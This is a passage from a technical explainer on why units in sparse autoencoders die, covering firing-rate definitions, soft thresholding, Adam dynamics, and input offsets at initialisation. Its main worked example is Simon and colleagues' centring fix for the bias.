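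| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | is silent on the evaluation set | depends on set size | depends on set size |
| *Beyond SAEs* | fires on under one input in a million | not applicable | borderline |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | fires on under 0.01% of inputs | not applicable | certain |

The windows differ by a factor of 1,000, so the same autoencoder could have very different dead fractions under two of these rules. An evaluation on held-out data tests the finished weights, while a window during training covers weights that were still changing, so a unit that has just died counts as live until the window has passed. The rules also differ in what they count as an input, which may be a token, a point on the globe or an entire document.

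In a wide autoencoder, a minimum firing rate can misclassify many rarely used units as dead. The units' firing rates add up to L0, the average number of units active per input, so with an L0 below 300, at most 3 million units can fire on 0.01% of inputs or more. If 0.01% were the minimum, at least 91% of the 34 million units in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder would count as dead, however well it was trained. They counted roughly 65%.

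Rarely used units can also be among the most interpretable. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a unit for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm sitting too high on an X-ray). It fired on 159 of 500,000 samples, about 0.03%. Its description predicted where it fired with an F1 score of 0.97 (1 is perfect). Across all the units, firing rate did not correlate with interpretability.

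"Dead" has more than one meaning. MacMillan and Ouellette also use it for an autoencoder in which a small set of units activates on every example, as in Code A.

### The cluster near one in ten million

A dead fraction can also be too low if it leaves out units that fire very rarely and have no clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues write that every unit would ideally end training either meaningful or completely dead, but many of their histograms of firing rates had two peaks. In one example, the peaks were at rates of about one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all the units in the higher-rate peaks were interpretable, while almost none in the lower-rate peaks were. They named the lower-rate group the ultralow density cluster.

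In small experiments, a gap in firing rate often separated the two groups. With many units and a strong L1 penalty, the groups overlapped, so firing rate alone was no longer enough to tell them apart. Bricken and colleagues then also used each unit's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors, and the interpretable group was clearly separate again.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work and described his results in a comment published with the original paper. He found no dead units, but more than half of his units fired on fewer than one input in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare units had almost the same encoder vector, though their decoder vectors were not similar. On one input, 95% of the rare units fired together. A second autoencoder with a different random start produced the same shared encoder direction, so the direction seemed to reflect something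 in the language model. Nanda could not work out what it meant. When he trained an autoencoder that was not allowed to use it, a new cluster formed around another direction.

By the usual count, Nanda's autoencoder had no dead units. The count is also unstable because the units in the cluster share a direction, so adding or removing one unusual input from the sample can change whether most of them look live or dead.

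Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) offered an explanation. The units in the cluster put almost all their encoder weight on the few neurons of the language model that are only weakly active across the dataset. Ordinary units put similar weight on those neurons but also have large weights on others.

The encoder's input is x − c, so the bias c allows a weight on a nearly silent neuron to lower a unit's pre-activation and help silence the unit. If a neuron's activity is always close to 0 and its entry in c is 0.1, the encoder receives about −0.1 from it on every input. A weight of 2 on that neuron then adds about −0.2 to the pre-activation, as if the unit's own bias were 0.2 lower.

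A unit that never finds a useful decoder vector adds to the penalty whenever it fires and does nothing for the reconstruction, so the gradient lowers its activation. Each step moves the encoder weights in the direction of −(x − c). This direction is nearly the same every time for the weakly active neurons, so the weights on those neurons build up, while the weights on all other neurons shrink towards zero. Every failing unit therefore ends up with the same encoder vector. Nothing pulls the decoder vectors together, so they stay close to random. The shared encoder direction depends on the language model's neurons and on c, which would explain why Nanda found it from two random starts.

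According to this account, the cluster consists of units that the L1 penalty was killing before they became useful. Anthropic confirmed some of its implications on larger models but presented it as a preliminary result.

A failing unit can keep firing at a very low rate for a long time because it receives a gradient only when it fires, so its decline slows as it fires less often. At a rate of one in 10 million, a unit would fire only about 800 times in Bricken and colleagues' entire run of 8 billion activations. They found that more of these units died with longer training, and they described such units as de facto dead. A working but rarely used unit can have the same firing rate as a failing one, so telling them apart requires examining their weights, the inputs that activate them, or how the reconstruction changes without them.

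### What to report beside L0

*Beyond SAEs* shows why it is useful to report dead and duplicate counts alongside L0. It applied plain sparse coding with 12,288 patterns to CLIP, an image model, and to Pythia-160M, a small language model. L0 was similar for both, at 116 for CLIP and 113 for Pythia, but the share of usable patterns was very different. On CLIP no pattern was dead, but 9,270 were duplicates, which left 25% usable. On Pythia 9,767 were dead and 2,144 were duplicates, which left 3% usable. L0 alone would not reveal this difference, and the dead count would miss the duplicates on CLIP.

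A useful report would give:

- the number of units, and the dead fraction on held-out data after training, with the number and kind of inputs and how many documents or images they came from
- the dead fraction again on a window ten times shorter, because a large difference means that many of the "dead" units are only rare
- the histogram of log firing rates, with a separate bar for units that never fired and a count of those that fire on more than 10% of inputs
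- the effective number of units
- the number of near-duplicate decoder vectors, with the similarity that counts as a duplicate

The mean Treves-Rolls score is worth adding only with the number of live units it covers. For code C, one would report L0 = 50 alongside a total of 1,000 units, 90% of them silent on both 1 million and 10 million inputs, 100 units firing on more than 10% of inputs, and an effective number of 100.

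## How a sparsity penalty switches units off

The L1 penalty, λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ), depends only on the total activation, not on which units supply it. If every active unit in codes A, B and C has an activation of 1, the penalty is 50λ per input under all three codes, although code A has 950 dead units and code B has none.

If two units have identical decoder vectors, activations of 3 and 0 give the same reconstruction as 1.5 and 1.5, and the L1 penalty is 3λ for both pairs. So if one unit is dead, splitting the activation between them would lower neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty. A penalty on squared activations would be lower with the split, because 1.5² + 1.5² is 4.5 and 3² is 9.

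### The best activation for one unit

Whether a unit should fire on an input depends on how much error it removes. Let d be its decoder vector, with length 1, and h its activation. Let r be the residual, here the part of the input that the other units leave unexplained. The loss on this input, leaving out the other units' penalties, is

‖r − hd‖² + λh = ‖r‖² − 2h(d·r) + h² + λh

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

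−2(d·r) + 2h + λ = 0, so h = d·r − λ/2

Activations cannot be negative, so the best value is

h = max(0, d·r − λ/2)

The penalty lowers every useful activation by λ/2 and makes zero the best value wherever d·r is λ/2 or less. Statisticians call this soft thresholding.

With λ = 2, the threshold is 1. If d·r is 5, the best activation is 4, and switching the unit on lowers the loss by 4² = 16. If d·r is 0.8, an activation of 0.8 would remove 0.64 of squared error but add 1.6 to the penalty, so the loss is lower with the unit off. A unit whose d·r never exceeds 1 should never fire.

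The other units matter because they determine r. In the toy case with λ = 0.1, unit 3 has an activation of 4.95 on the input (3, 4), which leaves a residual of (0.03, 0.04). This makes d·r 0.03 for unit 1 and 0.04 for unit 2. Both values are below the threshold of 0.05, so both units should be off. Without unit 3, d·r would start at 3 for unit 1 and 4 for unit 2, well above the threshold.

A penalty on L0 also switches off weak units, but doesn't shrink the others. If each active unit adds a fixed λ to the loss, the best activation is d·r when (d·r)² exceeds λ, and zero otherwise.

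The firing rate does not appear in the soft-threshold formula. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same result for a concept that is present with probability p. The probability multiplies both the error and the penalty, so it cancels. In principle, then, the penalty removes weak concepts and keeps strong ones, regardless of how often they occur.

They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 units on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their settings amount to a threshold of 0.512, below which a concept is best left out. They used the same penalty coefficient on every layer, but the number of units that never activated ranged from 6 to 422 per layer, or from 0.3% to 21% of the layer's units.

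The prediction about firing rates held up less well. To measure the shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey retrained the decoders without the penalty and recorded how much each unit's output grew. The growth had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the firing rate, although the derivation predicts no relationship. They also think interference from similar concepts lowers the activations of units for rare concepts in particular. Retraining the decoder cannot correct this, because it happens in the encoder, so they still expected no relationship and did not explain the correlation.

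Other penalties avoid the shrinkage but have their own problems. In February 2024, Anthropic described a penalty that pushes weak activations towards zero, as L1 does, but barely changes strong ones. It gave better reconstructions at the same L0, but many more units had high firing rates, some above 10%, and the units were much harder to interpret. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) instead penalises a measure of density that ignores the overall scale of the activations, because a penalty on their absolute size is lowest when every unit is off.

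### Optimal silence and trapped silence

A dead unit may be silent because firing would only raise the loss, or because it is stuck with bad weights and gets no gradient, even though better weights would make it useful. The number of dead units does not show how many are silent for each reason.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses autoencoders without biases or an L1 penalty, on inputs that rarely contain more than one concept at a time. If there are more units than concepts, each concept can have its own unit while all the weights of the surplus units are zero. The loss is then close to zero, provided the concepts' directions barely overlap, so reviving the surplus units would reduce it very little.

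In their example of a trap, the autoencoder has two units and keeps only the larger activation. Its two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are equally common. Unit 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder vector (½, ½), and unit 2 is dead. Unit 1 therefore has an activation of 1 on both inputs and reconstructs both as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½ on each.

The error would be zero if each input had its own unit, but gradient descent cannot get there from this state. The residual for the first input is (½, −½), which is perpendicular to unit 1's decoder vector, so a small change in the activation does not reduce the error. The decoder vector is already the best compromise between the two inputs, and unit 2 receives no gradient.

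Tang and colleagues also prove that such stuck points are common. Each way an encoder can divide the concepts among the units has a stuck point if it gives some unit two or more concepts. At these points, changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not lower the loss, as long as the same units stay active on the same concepts. Real training changes both at once and may escape, so the theorem does not establish how often units get stuck.

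The soft-threshold rule suggests a test for trapped silence, though one that is too easy to pass. The test is whether there is a direction d for which d·r exceeds λ/2 on some inputs, where r is now what the whole autoencoder leaves unexplained. In the two-unit example, the direction (1, −1)/√2 gives 0.71 on the first input, far above the threshold of 0.05 for λ = 0.1. But any badly reconstructed input supplies such a direction, that of its own residual, and a dead unit could lower the training loss by memorising that input if its encoder could pick it out. It is more useful to measure how much a revived unit would lower the loss on new data.

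Some dead units in large autoencoders do seem to be stuck at zero even though they could be useful. Tang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 units on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. When they gave dead units new weights, aimed at poorly reconstructed inputs, the final loss was lower than in ordinary training. If all the dead units had been surplus, the new weights would not have lowered the loss.

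Optimal silence is optimal only for the loss. A concept just below the threshold may be exactly what a researcher is looking for.

### Why pre-activations fall during training

Soft thresholding describes the best code for a given decoder. Arpit and colleagues asked how training moves the pre-activations, and they made two assumptions:

- The inputs have a mean of zero, every dimension has a variance of 1, and no two dimensions are correlated. Data with these properties are called whitened.
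- At every training step, each dimension of the residual is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Under the first assumption, a pre-activation wᵢ·x + bᵢ has mean bᵢ and variance ‖wᵢ‖², so the theory is mostly about the bias. Without a bias, a unit whose pre-activations are symmetric around zero would fire on half of all inputs.

Write J for the average reconstruction error and m for the number of input dimensions. In these autoencoders the decoder reuses the encoder's weights, so the gradient of J on the bias is the average of

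−2 × (slope of the activation function) × (wᵢ·r)

The slope is at most 1, wᵢ·r is at most ‖wᵢ‖ × ‖r‖ in size, and the average length of r is at most σ√m. The gradient therefore lies between −2σ√m‖wᵢ‖ and 2σ√m‖wᵢ‖.

Now add a regulariser R, which is any extra term in the loss, with weight λ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the mean pre-activation by

−η(∂J/∂bᵢ + λ ∂R/∂bᵢ)

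If λ ∂R/∂bᵢ is greater than 2σ√m‖wᵢ‖, the bracket is positive whatever the reconstruction error contributes, and the mean pre-activation falls. This is the first theorem. The second connects it to sparsity through Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable can be far from its mean. For a ReLU unit with a negative bias,

firing rate ≤ ‖wᵢ‖² / bᵢ²

This upper limit falls as the bias falls. The second theorem holds only for suitable values of λ and over a limited period of training.

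Two families of regulariser push a unit's bias towards values that switch the unit off. The first sums any increasing function of each unit's mean activation over all units. It includes the L1 penalty and, when the target is zero, an older penalty that pulls each unit towards a target rate. The second penalises the slope of the activation function multiplied by a power of the weight vector's length. Contractive autoencoders, which penalise the code's sensitivity to small changes in the input, use a penalty of this form. Training a denoising autoencoder to rebuild a clean input from a noisy copy has approximately the same effect as adding such a penalty.

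The activation function must never decrease, must have a slope between 0 and 1, and must approach zero for very negative inputs. ReLU, softplus (a smoothed ReLU) and the sigmoid qualify, though the sigmoid does so in general only with the first family. Tanh fails because it approaches −1 for very negative inputs, and maxout fails because it can go below zero.

A small change in the bias almost never changes a ReLU's slope, which is either 0 or 1, so the second family produces no bias gradient. According to the theory, strengthening a contractive penalty will therefore not make a ReLU code sparser.

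### Testing the assumptions

The proof depends heavily on the inputs having zero mean. If the mean input is μ, the mean pre-activation is wᵢ·μ + bᵢ, so changes in the weights also move it, and the bias gradient alone no longer determines whether it rises or falls. Activations inside real networks often have a mean far from zero, which can leave units dead before training begins. The assumption of equal variances matters less. Without it, the variance of a pre-activation depends on the direction of the unit's weight vector as well as its length, so the same bias makes some units fire less often than others.

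Real residuals are not independent noise, because they contain concepts that no unit has learned yet. But the bound hardly depends on the Gaussian assumption, since it uses only the residuals' mean squared size.

The condition in the first theorem is very hard to meet. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. With unit-length weights and σ = 0.1, the regulariser's bias gradient would have to exceed 2 × 0.1 × √784 = 5.6. For an L1 penalty with ReLU, that gradient is λ times the unit's firing rate. A unit that is always on would need λ above 5.6, and one that fires on 5% of inputs would need λ above 112. Arpit and colleagues used coefficients of at most 1 in their experiments. The bound allows for a residual that points exactly along the unit's weights on every input, so sparsity can increase even when λ is far too small to meet the condition.

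Neither theorem excludes dead units, because both limit the firing rate only from above. With Gaussian inputs and unit-length weights, a unit with a bias of 0 fires on 50% of inputs, and one with a bias of −1.64 fires on 5%. At −4.1, it fires on about one input in 50,000. The downward drift in bias that produces the units of code B will kill them if it continues. The L1 push weakens as the firing rate falls, but the gradient from the reconstruction error disappears along with it, so at a firing rate of zero no gradient remains to make the unit fire again.

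### When units died in the experiments

Arpit and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could be sparse in practice without dead units. They trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on 50,000 MNIST digits and on 50,000 8×8-pixel colour patches from CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the strength of the regulariser.

With ReLU and unit-length weights, a stronger contractive penalty left the activation fraction unchanged, as predicted. Denoising autoencoders became sparser with more noise, which the theory had not predicted. Arpit and colleagues traced this to a term that averages to zero over all possible noise but not over the limited number of noisy copies in a training run. When they added only that term to the reconstruction error, the codes also became sparser.

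In the denoising autoencoders with unit-length weights, the number of dead units began to rise only once the average activation fraction had fallen to about 0.05. With 1,000 units, that is an L0 of 50, the same as in codes A, B and C. Few units had died by then, so these codes had far more live units than code A. Without the length constraint, the activation fraction of the ReLU autoencoders never fell below 0.1.

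Arpit and colleagues conclude that fixing the weight lengths allows more sparsity before units start to die. According to their theory, one reason is that the firing rate depends on the bias relative to the weight length. If the length is free, the regulariser changes both, and the result is hard to predict. When the weight lengths were not fixed, the contractive autoencoders showed different trends on the two datasets.

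The 0.05 figure is not a general limit. The patches have 192 numbers and the digits 784, so the hidden layer of 1,000 units is small by current standards. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder had a far lower activation fraction. The experiments also only partly met the assumptions. Arpit and colleagues subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, which leaves neighbouring pixels correlated. For MNIST, they had to add 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing because, they said, the digits fit the assumptions poorly.

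### Penalty strength in current autoencoders

Simon and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the penalty itself causes units to die. They trained ReLU autoencoders on activations from one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, after centring the inputs so that no unit was dead at the start. With the L1 coefficient at 0.1, the highest of four settings, about 80% of the units died during training.

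*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports dead units at several levels of sparsity for an autoencoder with a modified L1 penalty. Only the overall penalty strength was tuned to reach each level.

| Autoencoder | L0 near 128 | L0 near 64 | L0 near 32 | L0 near 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 4,096 units | 3.1% dead | not given | 1.3% dead | 6.6% dead |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 units | 39% dead | 45% dead | 55% dead | not given |

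On Llama, the number of dead units rose consistently with the penalty, but on Pythia the trend reversed between the first two settings. The Llama run covered only about 400 million tokens, which the paper suggests may have been too few to activate some very specialised units, so the penalty may not account for all the dead units.

The paper gives another explanation for why units die under L1. When many decoder vectors point in similar directions, a tiny change in the input can move the best code from one set of units to another. A one-pass encoder cannot follow these jumps, and the paper argues that training then pushes the affected units below zero. It proves that adding a squared penalty makes the best code more stable, but it does not prove that instability kills units. The guarantee is also weak at the settings used for Llama, where it still allows the code to move up to 35 times as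 far as the input.

The same λ can produce different levels of sparsity in different autoencoders. In April 2024, Anthropic reported results for autoencoders with 131,072 units, on inputs rescaled to a common average length. Setting λ to 10 gave an L0 of 20 on one layer of a small model and 9 on a layer of another.

Strict sparsity can have similar effects without any penalty on activations. MacMillan and Ouellette fixed the number of active units directly, and their sparser autoencoders took much longer to bring dead units back into use, and some never did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw more dead units at an L0 of 15, even with an extra loss meant to revive them. These units fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as live. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

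### Why the penalty starts at zero

A newly initialised unit points in a random direction, so it usually matches inputs poorly. Anthropic's rescaling gives an input with m dimensions an average length of √m, so its dot product with a random unit-length direction has a standard deviation of about 1. Anthropic's default λ of 5 puts the threshold at 2.5. If the dot products are normally distributed and the other units don't yet reconstruct any of the input, only about 0.6% of dot products exceed the threshold. If the penalty applied at full strength from the first step, the loss would therefore be lower with the unit off for about 99.4% of unit-input pairs, compared with 50% if λ were zero.

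Anthropic therefore raised λ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training. Fewer than 1% of the units were dead at the end, without any method for reviving them, whereas the earlier recipe had often left many dead units in wide autoencoders. This improvement cannot be attributed to the warm-up alone, because the new recipe also changed the penalty, the initialisation and other settings, and Anthropic did not test every change separately. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder used the same form of penalty, but most of its units still ended up dead.

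*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a run with a similar schedule, in which both the learning rate and the regularisers rise over the first 1,000 steps. Well under 1% of the units were dead, but the paper attributes this to two additional loss terms.

Warm-up is especially important in *Feature Starvation* because its penalty is heavier on less active units. *Feature Starvation* multiplies each unit's share of the penalty by the square root of the ratio of a reference activity to the unit's own average activity, up to a maximum of 10. The multiplier is 2 for a unit with a quarter of the reference activity and 10 for a unit with a hundredth. A unit that is slow to start would therefore face a rising threshold, so the Llama run used equal penalties for the first part of training and then phased in the multipliers.

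The paper attributes its more even use of units to heavier penalties on the most active ones, but its formula gives those units the lightest penalties. The paper also uses a squared penalty, which does favour spreading activity across units, but its coefficient is only 0.0001.

### Learning rates and momentum

A large training step can overshoot a unit's best activation and turn the unit off. Suppose λ is 0.1 and d·r is 1.05, so the best activation is 1, but the current activation is 3. The gradient on the bias is −2.1 + 6 + 0.1 = 4. If only the bias changes, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the activation to 2.6, and later steps bring it close to 1. A learning rate of 0.8 lowers the pre-activation by 3.2, to −0.2. The unit is now off and receives no gradient from this input, even though the loss would be lower with it on. If the same step turns it off on every other input too, it has no gradient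 to turn it back on.

The experimental evidence for this is less clear than the arithmetic. Simon and colleagues write that raising the learning rate on synthetic data increased the share of dead units from near zero to over 90%, whether or not the inputs were centred. But according to the caption of the figure they cite, fewer than 6% of units were dead at every learning rate tested when the inputs were centred, and more than 84% were dead at every rate except the highest when they were not.

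Rarely active units face another danger from Adam, the optimiser used to train many of these autoencoders. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient. Each step is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. During a long silence both averages shrink towards zero, the first much faster. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a single new gradient g then produces a step of

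0.1g / √(0.001g²) ≈ 3.2

times the learning rate, for positive g, where a steady gradient would produce a step of 1. The weights also keep moving after the unit falls silent again, because the first average takes time to fade. In total, one activation moves them about 32 times as far as one ordinary step. Simon and colleagues describe how such an update can knock a unit straight back into permanent silence. They point to earlier work in which SparseAdam, a version that updates the averages only for units with a nonzero gradient, substantially reduced these deaths.

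## Inputs far from zero leave units dead from the start

Strong penalties and large training steps kill units during training, but in some autoencoders most units are dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with the same settings on many models. At the end of training, almost no units were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. Layers of a single model can differ almost as much. On ESM3, a language model for proteins, the share of dead units ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

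In the layers with many dead units, a few entries of the input vector were large and hardly changed from one input to the next. Simon and colleagues found that most of the units in these layers were already dead at initialisation. They had first expected the large entries to kill units slowly, by distorting the gradients.

### A constant part and a varying part

Write μ for the mean input. If all the biases start at zero, including the shared bias c, a unit's first pre-activation is

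wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, while the second varies. If the first term is much larger in magnitude, its sign determines whether the unit fires.

Suppose each input has 768 numbers. The first is always 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Encoder vectors usually start as random directions, here of length 1, so a typical weight has a size of about 1/√768, or 0.036. The first number therefore typically adds around +36 or −36 to a unit's pre-activation, while the others together add a varying amount with a standard deviation of about 1. A unit at −36 would fire only if the varying amount rose 36 standard deviations above zero, and a unit at +36 fires on every input.

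The offset compares the two parts without reference to any particular unit:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean input, and ‖σ‖ is the square root of the summed variances of all the entries. In the example, γ is 1,000/√767, or about 36. The number of entries that share the mean doesn't matter, so ten entries with means of 316 give the same offset as one with a mean of 1,000. Multiplying every input by the same number leaves γ unchanged, because it scales μ and σ equally.

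### From the offset to the share of dead units

Simon and colleagues used γ to derive the share of units that are dead at initialisation. Let m be the number of input dimensions, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

1. The dot product of a random unit-length vector with a fixed vector is approximately normal. Across units, wᵢ · μ therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√m.
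2. For the same reason, the varying part has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√m.
3. Over N inputs, the largest value of the varying part is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). For N = 100,000, C is 4.26.
4. A unit is dead if even this largest value cannot lift it above zero, which means that wᵢ · μ is below −C‖σ‖/√m.

Dividing that limit by the standard deviation from step 1 cancels √m and leaves

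share dead under ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

In a TopK autoencoder, a positive pre-activation is not enough, because a unit must also rank among the k largest of n. When γ is large, the constant parts differ so much between units that the varying parts barely change the ranking. The cutoff is then nearly the same for every input, at t_k standard deviations of the constant part, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). Using this cutoff in place of zero gives

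share dead under TopK ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With k = 64 and 8,192 units, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 5, C/γ is 0.852, so the formulas give a dead fraction of Φ(−0.852), or 20%, for ReLU and Φ(1.568), or 94%, for TopK. The 94% includes the units that never have a positive pre-activation.

The normal distribution is symmetric, so in a ReLU autoencoder as many units start always on as start dead. The table adds them.

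| Offset γ | ReLU: dead | ReLU: always on | ReLU: depends on the input | TopK: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% | over 99.9% | about 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 61% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 98% |
| no limit | 50% | 50% | 0% | 99.2% |

In the last row, a TopK autoencoder activates the same 64 units on every input. This is code A, which arises here without a sparsity penalty or training.

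### Testing the formulas

To test whether the offset causes the deaths, Simon and colleagues generated artificial inputs with 50 dimensions, each a sum of 5 out of 100 random directions plus a constant vector. A larger constant vector always produced more dead units, and the ReLU formula closely matched the counts. When they held the mean fixed and changed the spread, the death rates followed the same curves. The relationship also held when they changed the number of units or k.

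They then measured the share of dead units at initialisation for 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. Its rank correlation with γ was 0.82 for ReLU deaths and 0.89 for TopK deaths. A rank correlation compares only the order of the layers, and layers of the same model are not independent evidence. In some cases the predicted share is also accurate. At AlphaFold3's offset of about 15, the TopK formula predicts that 98% of units will be dead, and about 98% were.

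The formulas are less accurate where their assumptions fail:

- **Heavy tails.** The derivation assumes that the varying part is normally distributed. In one ESM3 layer, its largest value over 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations, not 4.3, so some units fired that should have been dead. At γ = 10, replacing 4.26 with 8 lowers the ReLU figure from 34% to 21%.
- **Small offsets.** The TopK formula needs a cutoff that hardly changes between inputs. It becomes accurate only above an offset of about 3, so the 3% in the first row of the table is a rough figure.
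- **Few directions.** The derivation treats the varying part as equally large for every unit. If the inputs vary mainly in a few directions, most units get much less of it than others, and some die for that reason alone.
- **Sample size.** C depends on N, but weakly. At γ = 5, the ReLU figure is 23% for 10,000 inputs and 17% for a million.

Doubling an input doubles all its pre-activations without changing their signs or order, so an input's length cannot affect whether a unit is dead. But large differences in length inflate the measured spread and make γ look too small, so Simon and colleagues normalised each input before measuring γ. Without this step, the relationship reversed within the vision model DINOv3-7B, where layers with larger measured offsets tended to have fewer dead units (a rank correlation of −0.61).

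### Two routes back to life

A large initial offset would matter little if training quickly revived the dead units. For one GPT-2 layer, 33% of the autoencoder's units were dead at initialisation, yet Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead units on every language model they tried.

The researchers followed the process on artificial inputs with an offset of 20. Units that had positive pre-activations but never made the top k became active again within about 200,000 steps. Units whose pre-activations were always negative took far longer, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. When the researchers froze the shared bias c, the first group recovered almost as before, but none of the second group did.

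Neither group receives a gradient, so each depends on changes elsewhere in the network. At first, the few live units all point roughly along μ, and their activations grow until together they reconstruct the mean. Their activations then shrink, which lowers the cutoff for the top k and lets other units in. A lower cutoff does not help a unit below zero, which depends instead on c moving towards μ to shrink the constant part of the encoder's input, x − c.

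The formula can also describe this recovery, because a unit that has always been dead still has its original weights. If c has covered a fraction β of the mean, the remaining offset is (1 − β)γ. In the artificial data with γ = 20, c covered about 90% of the mean in 2 million steps. That left an offset of about 2, for which the formula predicts that under 2% of units are still dead from the start, down from 42%. At offsets of 30 and above, c covered only 50–70% of the mean. Covering 60% reduces an offset of 30 to 12, for which the formula predicts that 36% of units are still dead, down from 44%.

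Recovery by the first route also kills units, because some live units overshoot as they shrink and fall below zero, where they join the units that depend on c to recover. These losses cancelled 29% of the gain from returning units at γ = 14 and half of it at γ = 20. At γ = 30, losses and gains nearly balanced, with 32% of units leaving the first group and 31% joining the second. Adding that 31% to the 44% dead from the start gives 75%. At offsets of 30 and above, the dead share levelled off at 75–90%.

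### Why the bias learns so slowly

The gradient on an encoder weight includes the input as a factor, so it grows with the input's mean, unlike the gradient on a bias. If an input entry is always 1,000, raising its weight by 0.001 raises the pre-activation by 1, while the bias c has to change by 1,000 to remove the offset.

Adam moves each entry of c by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At 0.001, the highest rate in Simon and colleagues' sweep, an entry can move by about 100 in 100,000 steps. AlphaFold3's mean vector has a length of about 80,000. After 100,000 steps on AlphaFold3, c had moved less than 0.3% of the way to the mean, and the same was true for one layer each of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and ESM3.

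The live units slow c down further, because once they reconstruct the mean, little error remains to push c in a consistent direction. When only c was trained, it covered about 99% of the mean within 120,000 steps at γ = 20. In normal training it covered about 87% in a million steps.

The initial death rate therefore depends on the ratio γ, but the recovery time also depends on the length of μ. A layer of AlphaFold3 and a layer of ESM3 both had offsets of about 15, but AlphaFold3's mean was 160 times longer. The autoencoders trained on these layers both started with about 98% of their units dead. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. Simon and colleagues do not explain why this AlphaFold3 figure is higher than the 72% in their main comparison.

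### What AuxK can and cannot reach

AuxK is an extra loss that trains dead units to reconstruct what the live units miss. It first applies ReLU to the dead units' pre-activations, so a unit with a negative pre-activation contributes zero to the extra reconstruction and gets no gradient from AuxK either. Although AuxK seems designed for this problem, it did not noticeably speed up c in the experiments.

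AuxK helped the other group, the units that are positive but outside the top k. It gives them a gradient, which helped them stay above zero while the live units shrank. Up to an offset of about 20, AuxK prevented nearly all new deaths below zero. By an offset of 30 it no longer did, and most of the units below zero had been there from the start anyway.

One of Simon and colleagues' own results fits this account poorly. On artificial data with an offset of 40, AuxK brought the number of dead units close to that of a centred autoencoder after about 800,000 steps. They attribute this to the same fall in the cutoff, sped up by the extra gradient. But a lower cutoff would not explain how units that start below zero return, so AuxK may affect them in some way that the account omits.

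### Starting the bias at the centre

If c has to reach the mean eventually, it can start there. The initial pre-activation is then wᵢ · (x − μ), which has no constant part. This is equivalent to subtracting the mean from every input and adds no computation once training has begun.

The table shows the share of units dead at initialisation in TopK autoencoders with 8,192 units and k = 64. Each model's results are from the layer with the most dead units after centring.

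| Model | Type | c starts at zero | c starts at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | protein | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| ESM2-650M | protein | 91.6% | 0% |
| DINOv3-B | vision | 86.4% | 1.0% |
| ModernBERT | language | 67.5% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | vision | 61.4% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | language | 32.7% | 0% |
| Pythia-70M | language | 3.6% | 0% |

The gains lasted through training. On a middle layer of ESM3 with an offset of about 8, ordinary training ended with around 75% of units dead, AuxK with about 25%, and centring alone with almost none. The main exception was Evo1, a genomic model whose activations vary in very few directions. Whitening helps in such cases because it equalises the variance in all directions. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) recommends whitening for other reasons.

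Centring also worked with JumpReLU, reducing the share of dead units after training from 67.7% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On AlphaFold3, a centred JumpReLU autoencoder also had no dead units, but this was not a success because its L0 was above 640 when the target was 64, so the code had lost most of its intended sparsity.

The choice of centre can matter. In four of the 19 models, a few extremely long input vectors pulled the ordinary mean away from where most inputs lie, so subtracting it gave the other inputs a new offset from zero. On one DINOv3-B layer, the dead share at initialisation was 57.6% without centring, 91.7% with the ordinary mean and zero with the geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. Extreme inputs affect it much less than the mean, which minimises the total squared distance. Simon and colleagues computed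 the geometric median from only 500 tokens.

Bricken and colleagues had already started c at the geometric median in 2023, because autoencoders failed on toy problems without a learned bias at both the input and the output. Gao and colleagues did the same, while *Gemma Scope* also subtracted c but started it at zero.

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, which left fewer than 1% of units dead, did not subtract c before the encoder. Without that subtraction, a unit below zero cannot return, because its pre-activation depends only on its own weights and bias, which receive no gradient. But Anthropic trained those autoencoders on language models, which tend to have small offsets, and the same recipe could do much worse on a protein model.

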